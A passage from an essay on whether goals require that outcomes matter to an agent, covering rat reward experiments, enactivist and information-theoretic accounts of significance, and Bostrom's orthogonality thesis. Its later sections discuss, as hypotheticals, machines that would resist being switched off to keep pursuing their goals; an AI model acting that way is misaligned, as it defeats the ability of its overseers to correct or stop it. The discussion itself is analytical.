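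Rescorla, however, found in the 1990s that pairing a food with illness once could reduce the action that had earned it, even if the rats never tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that rats in his apparatus could reach the food directly, whereas theirs had to press the lever and then push open a flap. So they trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, some with the lever first and others with the chain first, and rewarded them with sucrose in one session. Half the rats were injected with lithium immediately, and half six hours later, too late to connect it with the sucrose. In the test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed less of the action nearest the reward but just as much of the earlier one. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the earlier action as well.

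*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a forum post on the neuroscience of motivation, describes rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When they were full, they kept pressing but seldom opened the flap to collect the food. Their pressing suggests that they were after food, but their failure to collect it suggests that they didn't want any. A single list of goals with fixed values couldn't account for both behaviors, although a model that also recorded the distance to the reward could.

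In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment that seems to contradict incentive learning. As *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes it, a small metal lever came out of the wall for eight seconds, with a sound, and then a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to avoid the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. A second lever, with its own sound, was followed by a pleasant 17% sugar solution, and a third by nothing. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with drugs that produce an intense appetite for it. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although no salt came and they had only ever experienced saltiness as disgusting.

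So these rats didn't have to taste salt in their new state before they were drawn to it. The post suggests that timing matters. The lever came just before the salt, so it set off a bodily expectation of salt, which the brain's inborn systems could evaluate against the animal's needs. A rat that has to press, walk to a flap and open it acts too long before its drink for such expectations to help, so it has to rely on what it has learned about the value of drinking. This fits the experiment with two actions, but it is one writer's proposal, and nobody has shown that the brain divides the work this way.

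The salt lever was also a signal rather than a tool, since biting it had never produced any salt, so the rats' attraction to it wasn't goal-directed by the psychologists' definition. The experiment does show that an animal can be powerfully attracted to something without a memory of pleasure. It doesn't show attraction without any pleasure at all, because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, a salt appetite also makes salt taste better.

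### Wanting and liking

Berridge's earlier work with Terry Robinson separates attraction from pleasure more cleanly. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) used a poison to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in reward-related parts of rats' brains. Many scientists thought at the time that this chemical produced pleasure. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and will starve unless someone feeds them.

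Berridge and Robinson put drops of liquid into the rats' mouths and watched their reactions. A healthy rat licks its paws and sticks out its tongue when it tastes something sweet, and gapes when it tastes something bitter. The rats without dopamine reacted normally to sugar and bitter quinine. They also learned to dislike a taste after illness followed it, and a tranquilliser increased their pleasure reactions as it does in other rats. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them. Berridge (2018) explains in *Evolving Concepts* that the quotation marks distinguish these underlying processes from conscious feelings.

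Animals and people can also pursue an outcome without valuing it. Tan's essay *Can machines have desires?* cites a 1991 study in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly without the usual signs of enjoyment. In another study from that year, heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes to earn an injection of 3.75 milligrams of morphine, even though they rated that dose as worthless. They wouldn't work for salt water.

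If things matter to an animal because they feel good, these cases show that mattering and pursuit can each occur without the other. The rat without dopamine likes sugar but does nothing to get it, so anyone predicting its behavior only from how much it enjoyed sugar would be badly wrong. The patients worked hard for morphine they said was worthless. But "wanting" may itself be a way for things to matter, in which case the morphine did matter to them. A rat's facial reactions are also uncertain evidence of what it feels. Rats still react to sweet and bitter tastes after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the higher brain, and few people would be confident that such a rat enjoys anything.

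### Patients who know better

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost part of the front of his brain in an operation for a tumour. His intelligence scores remained high, and he could discuss social and moral problems sensibly. But he went into business with an unsuitable partner and lost his savings, and he could spend hours choosing a restaurant. Damasio came to believe that such patients decide badly because they no longer feel the emotions that steer other people away from bad options.

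In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others tested this with a card game. Each card from two of the four packs won $100, and each card from the other two won $50. Some cards also carried losses. Over ten cards, these came to $1,250 in the more generous packs and $250 in the others, which works out as

10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250 and 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250.

Ten healthy people soon preferred the $50 packs. Before reaching for a bad pack, they began to sweat slightly, even when they couldn't yet say what was wrong with it. Six patients with damage like EVR's did not sweat beforehand and kept choosing the bad packs, including three who could explain which packs were bad.

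A critic of explanatory separation needs a case like this, because the three patients seem to have had the same goal and relevant beliefs as the healthy players. A natural explanation is that losing didn't matter to them in the usual way, but three people are very few, and there is another explanation. In the original game the bad packs look best at first, because their large losses come later. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble giving up a preference they have already formed, which would be a fault in learning and needn't involve a loss of feeling.

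Other patients choose to do so little that they barely seem to have goals. Starting in the 1980s, the neurologist Dominique Laplane described people with damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. Left alone, such a patient may sit all day, unbothered, and report that nothing is going through his mind. If someone asks him to do a sum or play a game, he can do it well. Most of these reports describe one patient or a few.

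The largest experiment, by Liane Schmidt and others in 2008, tested only 13 such patients. When told how hard to squeeze a handgrip, they varied their force about as well as 13 people with Parkinson's disease. When they could instead win more money by squeezing harder, they squeezed about as hard for small sums as for large ones, while the people with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums. Yet the patients' sweating suggested that they did react to the size of the prize.

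We could describe these patients as wanting the money but lacking whatever turns a want into effort. If so, a person's goal and beliefs don't always explain what she does, because ordinary action also requires that the want produce effort. A defender of explanatory separation can answer that a patient who won't squeeze for money doesn't have money as a goal. This fits Michael Smith's view of desire as a disposition to act. But it means we can't learn the patient's goals from what he values, and it doesn't explain why his palms sweat.

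### Desire as a lesson

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder used findings like these in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) to argue that neither action nor pleasure makes something a desire. In Tan's account of the theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, which means being built so that representing it produces a learning signal. This signal strengthens whatever in the system led up to the reward. Desires usually cause action and pleasure, but someone could have a desire without either.

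Tan separates desire from action using the philosopher Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that can't move but hope for sunshine and dread storms. The case of the morphine patients separates desire from pleasure. The evidence for the learning signal itself comes from rats. In 2001 three neuroscientists played rats a tone and then stimulated the cells that release dopamine, and the hearing areas of the rats' brains reorganised to respond better to that tone. This didn't happen when the neuroscientists blocked the dopamine receptors in those areas.

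Schroeder can answer Quinn's example of the man with the radios, who is disposed to act but, as far as we know, has no reward. The rats that had lost almost all their dopamine are harder for his theory to explain. Tan cites Berridge and Robinson in support of a link between "wanting" and learning, but they argued that dopamine was *not* needed for learning new likes and dislikes. If dopamine carries the signal that makes something a reward, it's surprising that these rats could still learn to find a taste disgusting. Schroeder could reply that learning to dislike a taste differs from learning to do what brings a reward, and that only the latter defines desire.

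Tan also argues that machines can plausibly have desires. In a common design for learning programs, one part chooses actions and another predicts reward, and an error signal like the one in Q-learning corrects both. If Schroeder is right, such a program may already want its rewards, without needing consciousness or a body. This supports constitutive separation only if being a reward is not a way of mattering. Someone who thinks that things matter only to beings with feelings will say that the program has desires even though nothing matters to it. Someone else could use the same program to argue that a learning signal is not enough to make a desire.

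### Vulcans and machines

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. They are conscious, so they see colours and follow arguments, but nothing feels good or bad to them. They can still have serious aims, such as understanding the universe or helping those around them. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and concludes that a conscious being can have moral standing without the capacity for pleasure or suffering.

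If Vulcans are possible, a being can have goals without feeling. However, a Vulcan who devotes her life to physics presumably judges it worth doing, and according to the guise of the good theory, that is enough for it to matter to her. So she is a counterexample to the claim that goals require feeling, but not yet an example of constitutive separation. Part of the reason we find it wrong to kill her may be that we can't help imagining she would mind.

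People who lose part of their emotional lives seem to choose badly, and Laplane's patients hardly start anything. These cases show only what happens when a brain loses something it had come to rely on. They don't show that Chalmers's Vulcan would sit still all day, because a Vulcan or a machine that never had emotions may not need them to act.

We also can't look for "liking" in a machine the way Berridge does in a rat. A rat's tongue movements count as evidence partly because apes, monkeys and human babies make similar ones, probably inherited from a common ancestor. If a robot made the same movements in response to sugar, they would only be evidence of its designers' choices.

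The devaluation test is easier to apply to programs. Suppose engineers take the video-game program that learned to turn right for a chest worth 10 points and show it the chest on its own, now worth minus 10. They then put it back at the start with learning turned off. Its stored estimate for turning right is still 2.25, so it turns right, like Adams's heavily trained rats. A chess program that only searches ahead would change its moves immediately if someone reset checkmate to count as a loss. By the psychologists' test, the chess program is goal-directed and the video-game program has a habit, but on Butlin's account only the video-game program has a goal.

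## From the 1990s: survival as the source of significance

Neither of those programs is harmed by failing. The chess program will still be on the disk tomorrow if it loses every game today, whereas a rat that keeps failing to find food will die. Since the 1990s, a school of biologists and philosophers has treated this difference as the source of significance, arguing that outcomes matter to living things because living things have to keep themselves alive.

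### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, anticipated this idea. He attacked cybernetics in a 1953 essay and included the criticism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought that Rosenblueth and colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking ships, much as a hammer serves a carpenter's purpose of driving nails. A microphone and a steering mechanism help the torpedo serve that purpose better, but Jonas denied that they give it a purpose of its own.

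Jonas thought an animal has something the torpedo lacks, a desire or fear that connects what it perceives with what it does, and he traced this to metabolism. An organism constantly replaces the matter it consists of, and it exists only as long as it goes on doing so. A torpedo can lie in a store for ten years and still be a torpedo, but an animal that stops eating and breathing soon ceases to exist. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence in a way that no machine is. (Bacterial spores are an awkward case, because they can almost stop their metabolism for years and then revive.)

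Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The meaning of life*, says that Jonas found similar limits in general system theory, which looks for principles common to all kinds of organised systems. But Jonas didn't offer a better scientific theory of purpose. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he thought that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology, the study of experience as we live it. We know from our own hunger what it is to need something, and we recognise need in other living things. This is unlikely to persuade someone who sees no need in an amoeba. Jonas also admitted the difficulty of fitting purposes into a world of mechanical causes. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, quotes him calling it an "as yet completely unsettled problem".

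### How sugar becomes food

The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela approached the same question through the organisation of cells. In the 1970s he and Humberto Maturana had defined a living thing as an autopoietic, or self-producing, system, one made up of processes that produce the parts they depend on. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, which keeps the ingredients of the reactions together.

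In the 1990s Varela used a bacterium swimming towards sugar to explain how such a system gives things significance. A sugar molecule has a certain shape and mass whether or not anything eats it, but chemistry alone doesn't make it food. It becomes food when there is a cell that can break it down and use the energy and carbon to go on producing itself. Enactivists, as members of this school call themselves, use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism's activity gives value to the things around it. (Others also use the name, and *Living systems*, a critique of enactivism, confines itself to theories that put autopoiesis at the centre.)

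Weber and Varela's *Life after Kant* (2002) combined this work with Jonas's. Kant thought we must judge organisms as if they had purposes but can't know that they do. Weber and Varela claimed that biology could now go further, because self-production shows how a natural thing can have purposes of its own.

But the fact that sugar is food for a cell doesn't by itself show that sugar matters to the cell. A candle flame melts wax, and the wax feeds the flame, yet few people think that wax matters to the flame. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that autopoiesis leaves out degrees of better and worse, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. Suppose a cell needs at least 10 units of sugar to keep going. It is just as alive with 12 units and falling as it is with 50, so nothing in the definition of autopoiesis makes 12 worse than 50. Once the level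 drops below 10, the cell soon dies, and nothing can be bad for it anymore.

Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether a change brings it closer to the limit of what it can survive, and it acts to reverse changes that do. If the cell responds to a drop from 20 to 12 by swimming to look for more sugar, the drop is already a problem for it while it is still alive.

Adler's results suggest that at least part of *E. coli*'s steering responds to molecules outside the cell and not to how close the cell is to starving, which makes it harder to say whether sugar matters to the bacterium. *Azospirillum brasilense* is a better example of adaptivity because its steering depends on its metabolism.

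In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used these ideas to define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its relation to its surroundings and helps to sustain itself by doing so. The definition has three conditions. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings through its own activity, which a stone doesn't do. It must be a source of what happens between it and its surroundings, so someone who slips on ice is not acting. And it must regulate what it does by some norm, which a person doesn't do during a muscle spasm.

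The torpedo meets the second condition because it supplies its own energy and steers. It fails the first because a factory makes its parts and a crew maintains them. It also seems to fail the third, because missing the ship is a failure only by the navy's standard. If the definition captures what it is to have goals of one's own, constitutive separation is false for original goals. But someone who thinks the torpedo has goals can reply that Barandiaran and his co-authors have defined a narrower kind of agent. They need an argument that norms can't come from anywhere else, and a defender of selected functions would say that norms come from natural selection.

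Enactivists can answer that an organism's present organisation is enough to give its parts functions. The rest of the body depends on the heart to pump blood, and the heart depends on the rest of the body, so a heart that pumps too slowly is failing by a standard that comes from the body's present needs. On this account, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it beats, even though he has no ancestors whose hearts pumped blood.

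Researchers who build cells from chemicals may eventually be able to test some of this. Stano's *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* (2023) describes tiny compartments that engineers could design to detect molecules given off by a cancer and release a drug in response. The molecules mean "cancer" to the engineers, who chose in advance what the compartment should respond to. They make no difference to the compartment itself, which produces the drug but not its own parts. Stano contrasts this with a synthetic cell that maintains itself and could come to respond to signals because of what they do for it. Nobody had made a living synthetic cell when he wrote.

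### Putting a number on survival

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) turned the idea into a formula. Ordinary information theory measures how closely two things correlate, but not what the correlation means to anyone. A rock's temperature, for example, carries information about the weather, but the rock makes no use of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful for a system, or "semantic", if the system needs it to go on existing.

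They begin with viability, a measure of how well a system keeps itself in existence. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system will be in state *x* at some later time, its viability is

*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

which is the negative of its entropy. If the system is certain to end up in one particular state, *V* is 0, the highest possible value. If it is equally likely to end up in any of eight states, *V* is −3. The reason for using entropy is that living arrangements of matter are extremely rare. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite, there are about 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times as many ways to arrange the atoms of *E. coli* as there are ways that make a living cell. A system that could be in almost any arrangement is therefore almost certainly dead.

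The next step is to scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else as it was, and measure how much viability falls, which is the value of the information. If we moved birds that had hidden food for the winter into one another's forests, they would be more likely to starve, even if the new forests were just as rich, because they would rely on their memories and look for it in the wrong trees. Rocks swapped between fields would last as long as before. Hurricanes moved from one stretch of warm sea to another would also be just as likely to survive, at least over the next hour.

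A small example shows how the calculation works. Imagine a system that stores two facts, each worth one bit: whether its food is on the left or the right, and whether a wall is red or blue. With its memory intact, it always finds the food and ends in a single living state, so its viability is 0. If we scramble the memory of the location, it goes to the right place only half the time. The rest of the time it dies and decays into one of eight dead states, each as likely as the others. The living state now has probability 1/2 and each dead state has probability 1/16, so the entropy is

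½ × log₂ 2 + 8 × (1/16) × log₂ 16 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 bits.

Losing the bit about location lowers viability by 2.5 bits, which is the value of the stored information. Scrambling the colour of the wall makes no difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the amount of semantic information as the least information we can preserve without changing viability, so only one of the two stored bits, the one about location, is meaningful here.

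They ran a similar calculation on a computer model. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, knows exactly where its food is, and can eat anything within one place of itself. The food is equally likely to be in any of the five places, so knowing its exact location takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat immediately if the food is in any of the middle three places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, which takes about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to it. Scrambling all the information would reduce the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits.

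Information can also have a negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. It would show persistence and plasticity, and an observer could predict its path by assuming that its goal is to avoid food, even though reaching that goal is bad for it. Predictive separation holds easily here, and the survival account describes how well the bacterium fares but doesn't identify its goal.

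The formula also gives states content that doesn't depend on their history. In the toy case, the "left" memory has the content that the food is on the left, and leaves the wall's colour open. Swampman's memory of the way to his kitchen would have content straight away if it helped him survive. But the formula doesn't settle Fodor's question about the frog. It would give the frog's brain state probabilities, perhaps 90% for a fly and 10% for a pellet, without picking one as what the state means.

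### What the observer still chooses

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise theories in which a scientist assigns the goal from outside, as when an economist assumes that a trader wants to make money. They want a definition grounded in the system itself, but they acknowledge that the scientist still has to decide what counts as the system and what as its surroundings, how far ahead to look, and how likely each starting condition is. The scientist also chooses how to measure viability, how to measure correlation, and how to scramble that correlation.

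These choices affect the answer. A bird's memory of where it hid its food has almost no value over the next hour, since the bird won't starve that soon, but the same memory has a high value over a year. We therefore can't use the formula to decide whether the hidden food matters to the bird this morning until we have chosen a time span.

Negative entropy can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a system's memory leads it into a freezer, where it always ends in the same frozen, dead state. Its viability is 0, the maximum. If we scramble the memory, it freezes half the time and otherwise survives in a single living state, so its viability is −1. The information that kills it is therefore worth one bit by this measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that a system can have low entropy without being in a state that lets it maintain itself. They suggest using the probability of being in such a state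 instead. This would correctly count the memory as harmful, since it reduces the chance of survival from one half to zero. But someone would have to specify which states count, and nobody can do that for a real bacterium.

They argue that viability is less arbitrary than an economist's goal because it applies to any physical system and because a system usually has to exist to achieve anything else. They also suggest choosing the system, time and starting conditions that maximize the measures of semantic information, which might even detect agents automatically, though they leave this for future work. This could remove some of the arbitrariness, but if we replaced viability with the number of ships sunk, the same procedure would show which of a torpedo's signals help it sink ships. The mathematics identifies the information that serves an end without showing that the end matters to the system.

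Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, proposes using semantic information to rank AI systems by their degree of agency, as a basis for regulating them. The ranking would depend on where we draw each system's boundary. A program's files stay on a disk whatever information the program has, so that information would have about as little value as a rock's. If the system is the whole service, including the company that will close it down if it gives poor answers, the same information may be very valuable.

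### Reward as the relief of a need

An animal doesn't calculate its chances of survival, so the survival account needs a simpler rule that could guide behaviour from moment to moment. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed one in 2011 and developed it in 2014. They assume that the body has a set point for each thing it needs, and they define drive as how far the body is from its set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive.

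Suppose an animal's energy level is *h*, its set point is 10, and its drive is the squared distance from that point. Then *k* units of food give a reward of

*r* = (10 − *h*)² − (10 − *h* − *k*)².

The same two units of food can be very welcome, neutral or unpleasant.

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after two units | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

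An animal guided by this rule gains nothing by starving itself for the pleasure of eating if later rewards count for less, as they do in Q-learning. If its level falls from 10 to 6, its reward is −16, and a meal that takes it back to 10 earns 16. But when the animal decides whether to skip food, the later meal is worth only 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, so skipping food loses 1.6 overall. Keramati and Gutkin showed more generally that, with such discounting, an animal that seeks as much reward as possible will also keep its body close to its set points. This explains how a creature could stay alive by pursuing rewards without knowing anything about survival.

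The rule fits some of the rat experiments but not all. A rat that has only ever had a drink while thirsty may still expect a large reward from it when sated, which would explain why incentive learning is necessary. But the rats that leapt on the salt lever had only ever found salt disgusting, so a learner that stored only past rewards would have avoided the lever. To explain why they leapt on it, we would have to suppose that a rat can also work out, or sense, what salt would do for it now.

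The rule bears on predictive separation because the distance from the set point both predicts behaviour and, on the survival account, makes food matter. A forecaster who ignored the animal's level would do badly, but he could record the level and the set point as two numbers without mentioning that the animal dies at zero. We could also give the rule to a toy robot, with a number in its memory labelled "energy" that doesn't measure any real supply of energy. The robot would seek imaginary food when the number was low, but it would come to no harm if the number stayed at zero for years. So a system can follow the rule without having the needs that the rule describes in an animal.

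### Ends that do nothing for survival

In 1981 the Irish republican Bobby Sands died in prison after refusing food for 66 days to demand that the British government treat him and his fellow inmates as political prisoners. By Keramati and Gutkin's rule, every day of the strike made things worse for him, and his viability fell until he died. But the demand plainly mattered to him. Many people also collect stamps, learn dead languages or train for races, and most of them would live just as long if they didn't.

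An enactivist could say that survival is the source of significance but does not determine how much something matters. On this view, Sands could care about his demand only because he was a living being with needs, even though his survival was not what he cared about. This may be true, but it makes the theory much less informative. It would explain which kinds of system can have something matter to them, but we would need another theory to explain which outcomes matter and how much.

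In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama give a bolder reply: people maintain a web of habits as well as a body. Each habit keeps itself going because acting on it strengthens it. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, they form an identity that can do well or badly, as a body can. Smaller goals serve larger ones, and the largest is to maintain the whole web of habits.

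Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. He tries the fridge, the pantry and a shop before he finds the drink in a café, then looks for the glass in two places in the kitchen. Tap water would have quenched his thirst. Barandiaran and Rama suggest that he goes to this trouble because the drink brings him comfort and nostalgia and is part of how he sees himself.

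They also say what makes behaviour like this goal-directed. It must begin in relation to the goal, adjust to obstacles, and end differently depending on whether it succeeds. The last requirement most distinguishes their account from that of the cyberneticists. If the guest finds no ginger ale at the shop, he tries somewhere else or settles for tea, and he may feel frustrated or relieved, whereas a washing machine stuck in its cycle just repeats it.

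The requirement helps with the old problem of explaining how a system can fail to reach its goal. If a goal were just the state in which a system tends to end up, no system could miss its goal, and, as Barandiaran and Rama point out, the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They illustrate their alternative with a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A again. Babies look at the adult more after a mistaken search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy, even though the reach alone would make A look like the goal. Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. They were surprised to find hardly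 any published reports of what babies do next if nobody interrupts them, though psychologists told them that some go straight on to B.

The account explains the ginger ale better than the hunger strike. Perhaps Sands was maintaining an identity, if he felt that giving in would destroy the person he was. But his death ended his habits, and someone who wanted above all to maintain a web of habits would have had reason to accept food and rebuild what he could. People who want to change raise a similar problem. An alcoholic who has organised her life around drinking may want to stop, even though succeeding would undo most of the web that is supposed to give her goals their point. Barandiaran and Rama could say that she is maintaining some deeper part of herself, but if we can always find such a part afterwards, the claim that every goal serves self-maintenance no longer rules anything out.

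A machine might also meet the three behavioural requirements. An engineer could build a robot waiter that looks for ginger ale in several places, offers tea if it finds none, and raises its estimate of how likely the shop is to be out of stock. Barandiaran and Rama would deny that the robot's goal is its own, because designers and users assign an artefact's goals from outside and the robot's existence is not at risk. But then the waiter differs from the guest in how precarious its existence is, not in how it responds to failure.

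### Being good for something, and being its good

A further objection would apply even if every goal served survival. Suppose the robot must recharge daily or lose everything it has learned, and it detects its falling charge and returns to its dock in time. In one sense, it now has something to lose and acts to keep it. Many people would still doubt that recharging matters to the robot, and they could have the same doubt about a bacterium.

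The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes functional good from final good in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), which helps explain this doubt. Something is functionally good for a thing if it helps the thing work well, as oil is good for a car. A final good is worth having or pursuing for its own sake. A car has no final good because it isn't pursuing anything.

Korsgaard argues that animals have a final good because of the way they function. A deer stays alive by finding grass attractive and wolves frightening, and by acting on these responses. Its own good condition is therefore a goal of its actions as well as a result of them. On this view, things matter to a creature that maintains itself by experiencing some of them as good for it and others as bad, and self-maintenance without such experience is not enough.

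This answers the objection but creates a problem for the survival account. If "experiencing as good" only means having a state that leads to approach, then the robot experiences its dock as good and the torpedo experiences the ship as good. If it means that things feel welcome or unwelcome, then feeling is the source of significance, and survival explains only why animals came to have the feelings they do. Korsgaard means the second. Her view can accommodate people like Sands more easily, because she also thinks that people can step back from what attracts them and ask whether it is worth pursuing. But on her view the bacterium has only a functional good, unless it feels something too.

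### Parts that have needs of their own

*Desire homuncularism* argues that a mind's parts must themselves care. This claim builds on an idea that interested Dennett late in his career, that neurons are living cells and have to get energy and keep themselves alive, whereas the parts of a computer do not.

Its comparison of a company with a volunteer club is partly about how each responds when its parts change. A company that replaces its accountant still pursues profit. A club's aims are a compromise between what its members want, so they shift when two members who love hiking leave and two who prefer chess join. According to the theory, a mind is like the club in that its parts help determine its goals as well as serve them.

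This suggests another explanation for how people can pursue things that are bad for their survival. A club might spend its last money on a campaign and close down because its members care about the campaign and not about the club. But the comparison explains a hunger striker less well, since his neurons starve along with him. If his neurons' needs set his goals, it is hard to see how he could hold out for 66 days.

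The theory also has to explain where the simplest caring comes from. *Desire homuncularism* follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who starts with two physical processes that would each soon run down alone but keep each other going. In Deacon's best-known example, one chemical process makes molecules that assemble into a shell, and the shell stops the ingredients of that process from drifting apart. Neither process cares about anything. If the pair has a simple form of caring, that caring has come from parts that don't care, and we need a reason why the same couldn't happen in a larger system, such as a chess program. If the pair doesn't care, the theory still has to say when caring begins. The theory's proponent insists that the requirement concerns organisation, not biology, so an artificial system could in principle meet it.

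If the theory is right, real caring might also affect behaviour. *Desire homuncularism* claims that a system indifferent to its goals would be easier to shut down, while one with something at stake would be more likely to fight for them. This would count against predictive separation if two systems had the same goals and the same beliefs about how to reach them, but only the one that cared resisted. However, a chess planner that cares about nothing could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and prevent this for the same reason that it protects its queen. To show that caring affects behaviour, one would have to find resistance that such planning doesn't predict.

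## From 2012: goals defined and measured in artificial agents

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any agent whose goal lies some way in the future has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on existing. A chess planner that stops people switching it off, only because it couldn't win otherwise, is an example. Bostrom also argued that we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. Other researchers have since tried to define exactly when a system has a goal, and to measure how strongly its behaviour supports attributing one to it.

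### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have almost any combination of intelligence and final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any person might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

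Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, and he says it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is really worth doing and be motivated by that discovery. One is Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Even if Hume was wrong, the agent might have other desires that outweigh this motivation, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral facts. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday,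 and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

The thesis doesn't need constitutive separation. If having a goal guarantees that the outcome matters to the agent, then the sand matters to this machine, which is hard to believe but consistent with the thesis. The thesis conflicts only with views that limit what can matter. Anscombe would ask what the machine sees in knowing the number of grains, and if there were no answer, she would doubt that it wanted to know. Barandiaran and Rama would ask how counting helps the machine maintain itself. Bostrom could reply that a system with nothing like our beliefs and desires might still steer the world towards any outcome. Anscombe could accept this and still refuse to say that the system wants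 the outcome.

When Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to forecast behaviour, he has to assume that a machine's goal predicts what it will do whether or not the goal matters to it. He suggests that we could predict a machine's behaviour from the goal its designers gave it, from the motives of a person whose brain it copies, or from the subgoals that would help with almost any final goal. None of these methods involves asking whether the goal matters to the machine. If two machines with the same intelligence and final goal behaved differently because only one of them cared about the goal, Bostrom's graph of intelligence against final goals would need a third axis to predict their behaviour.

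### Whether learning changes a goal

In June 2024 Nicolas Villarreal argued in *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* that Bostrom's two axes are connected. He posted the essay on his blog, *Pre-History of an Encounter*, and on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI. Semiotics is the theory of signs, and Villarreal thinks a goal is a sign, meaning a symbol that an agent can distinguish from its other symbols.

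A first-order sign stands directly for something, as the bend of a thermostat's metal strip stands for the temperature. A higher-order sign relates other signs to each other. Villarreal holds that a sign gets its meaning from these relations, and that the more orders of signs an agent can create and remember, the more intelligent it is. If the agent learns something it can use in its plans, the sign for its goal gains new relations, so the sign's meaning changes. He concludes that a very intelligent agent couldn't have a very simple goal.

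Villarreal's example is a program that learns to find yellow cheese in a video-game maze. If the cheese turns white, a simple program may chase other yellow things. A superintelligent program would realise that the maze is a game running on a computer, and might look for a way to recreate the old version with yellow cheese. In his view, the superintelligent program's goal is far more complicated than the simple program's.

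One commenter replied that we can describe both programs' goals from the outside, in our own terms. The cleverer program has a richer idea of its goal, but the goal may be the same. A five-year-old who wants to walk on the moon might think it is a lamp in the sky. If she becomes an astronaut, she will know about its gravity and dust, but a walk on the moon would fulfil her goal at either age. Learning can also destroy a goal. A child who wants to catch Father Christmas on the stairs will probably give up once she learns that he isn't real.

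Another commenter argued that new knowledge might change a sign's relations without changing its meaning, and that signs have no fixed order. For example, mathematicians can treat a real number as a basic object or define it by its relations to fractions. Villarreal answered that these are two signs that share a name but carry different information. This suggests that the two sides count goals differently. The astronaut's goal has changed if we count by the agent's own description, but not if we count by what would satisfy it.

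Villarreal also claims that learning about the world competes with every other final goal, so only the goal of intelligence itself is compatible with every level of intelligence. A commenter replied that an agent might explore as a means to something else, and that an agent that loved exploring could also have alien goals.

Villarreal's last argument, about culture, is that a machine that learns human language will learn what people associate with words like "should". He expects this to influence its goals. When a commenter asked which way greater intelligence would push an agent's goals, he couldn't name a direction, but he expected agents of similar intelligence in similar surroundings to have similar goals. He also said that his argument against alien values was statistical, not logical. It therefore doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are possible, but Villarreal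 could still be right about the machines people are likely to build.

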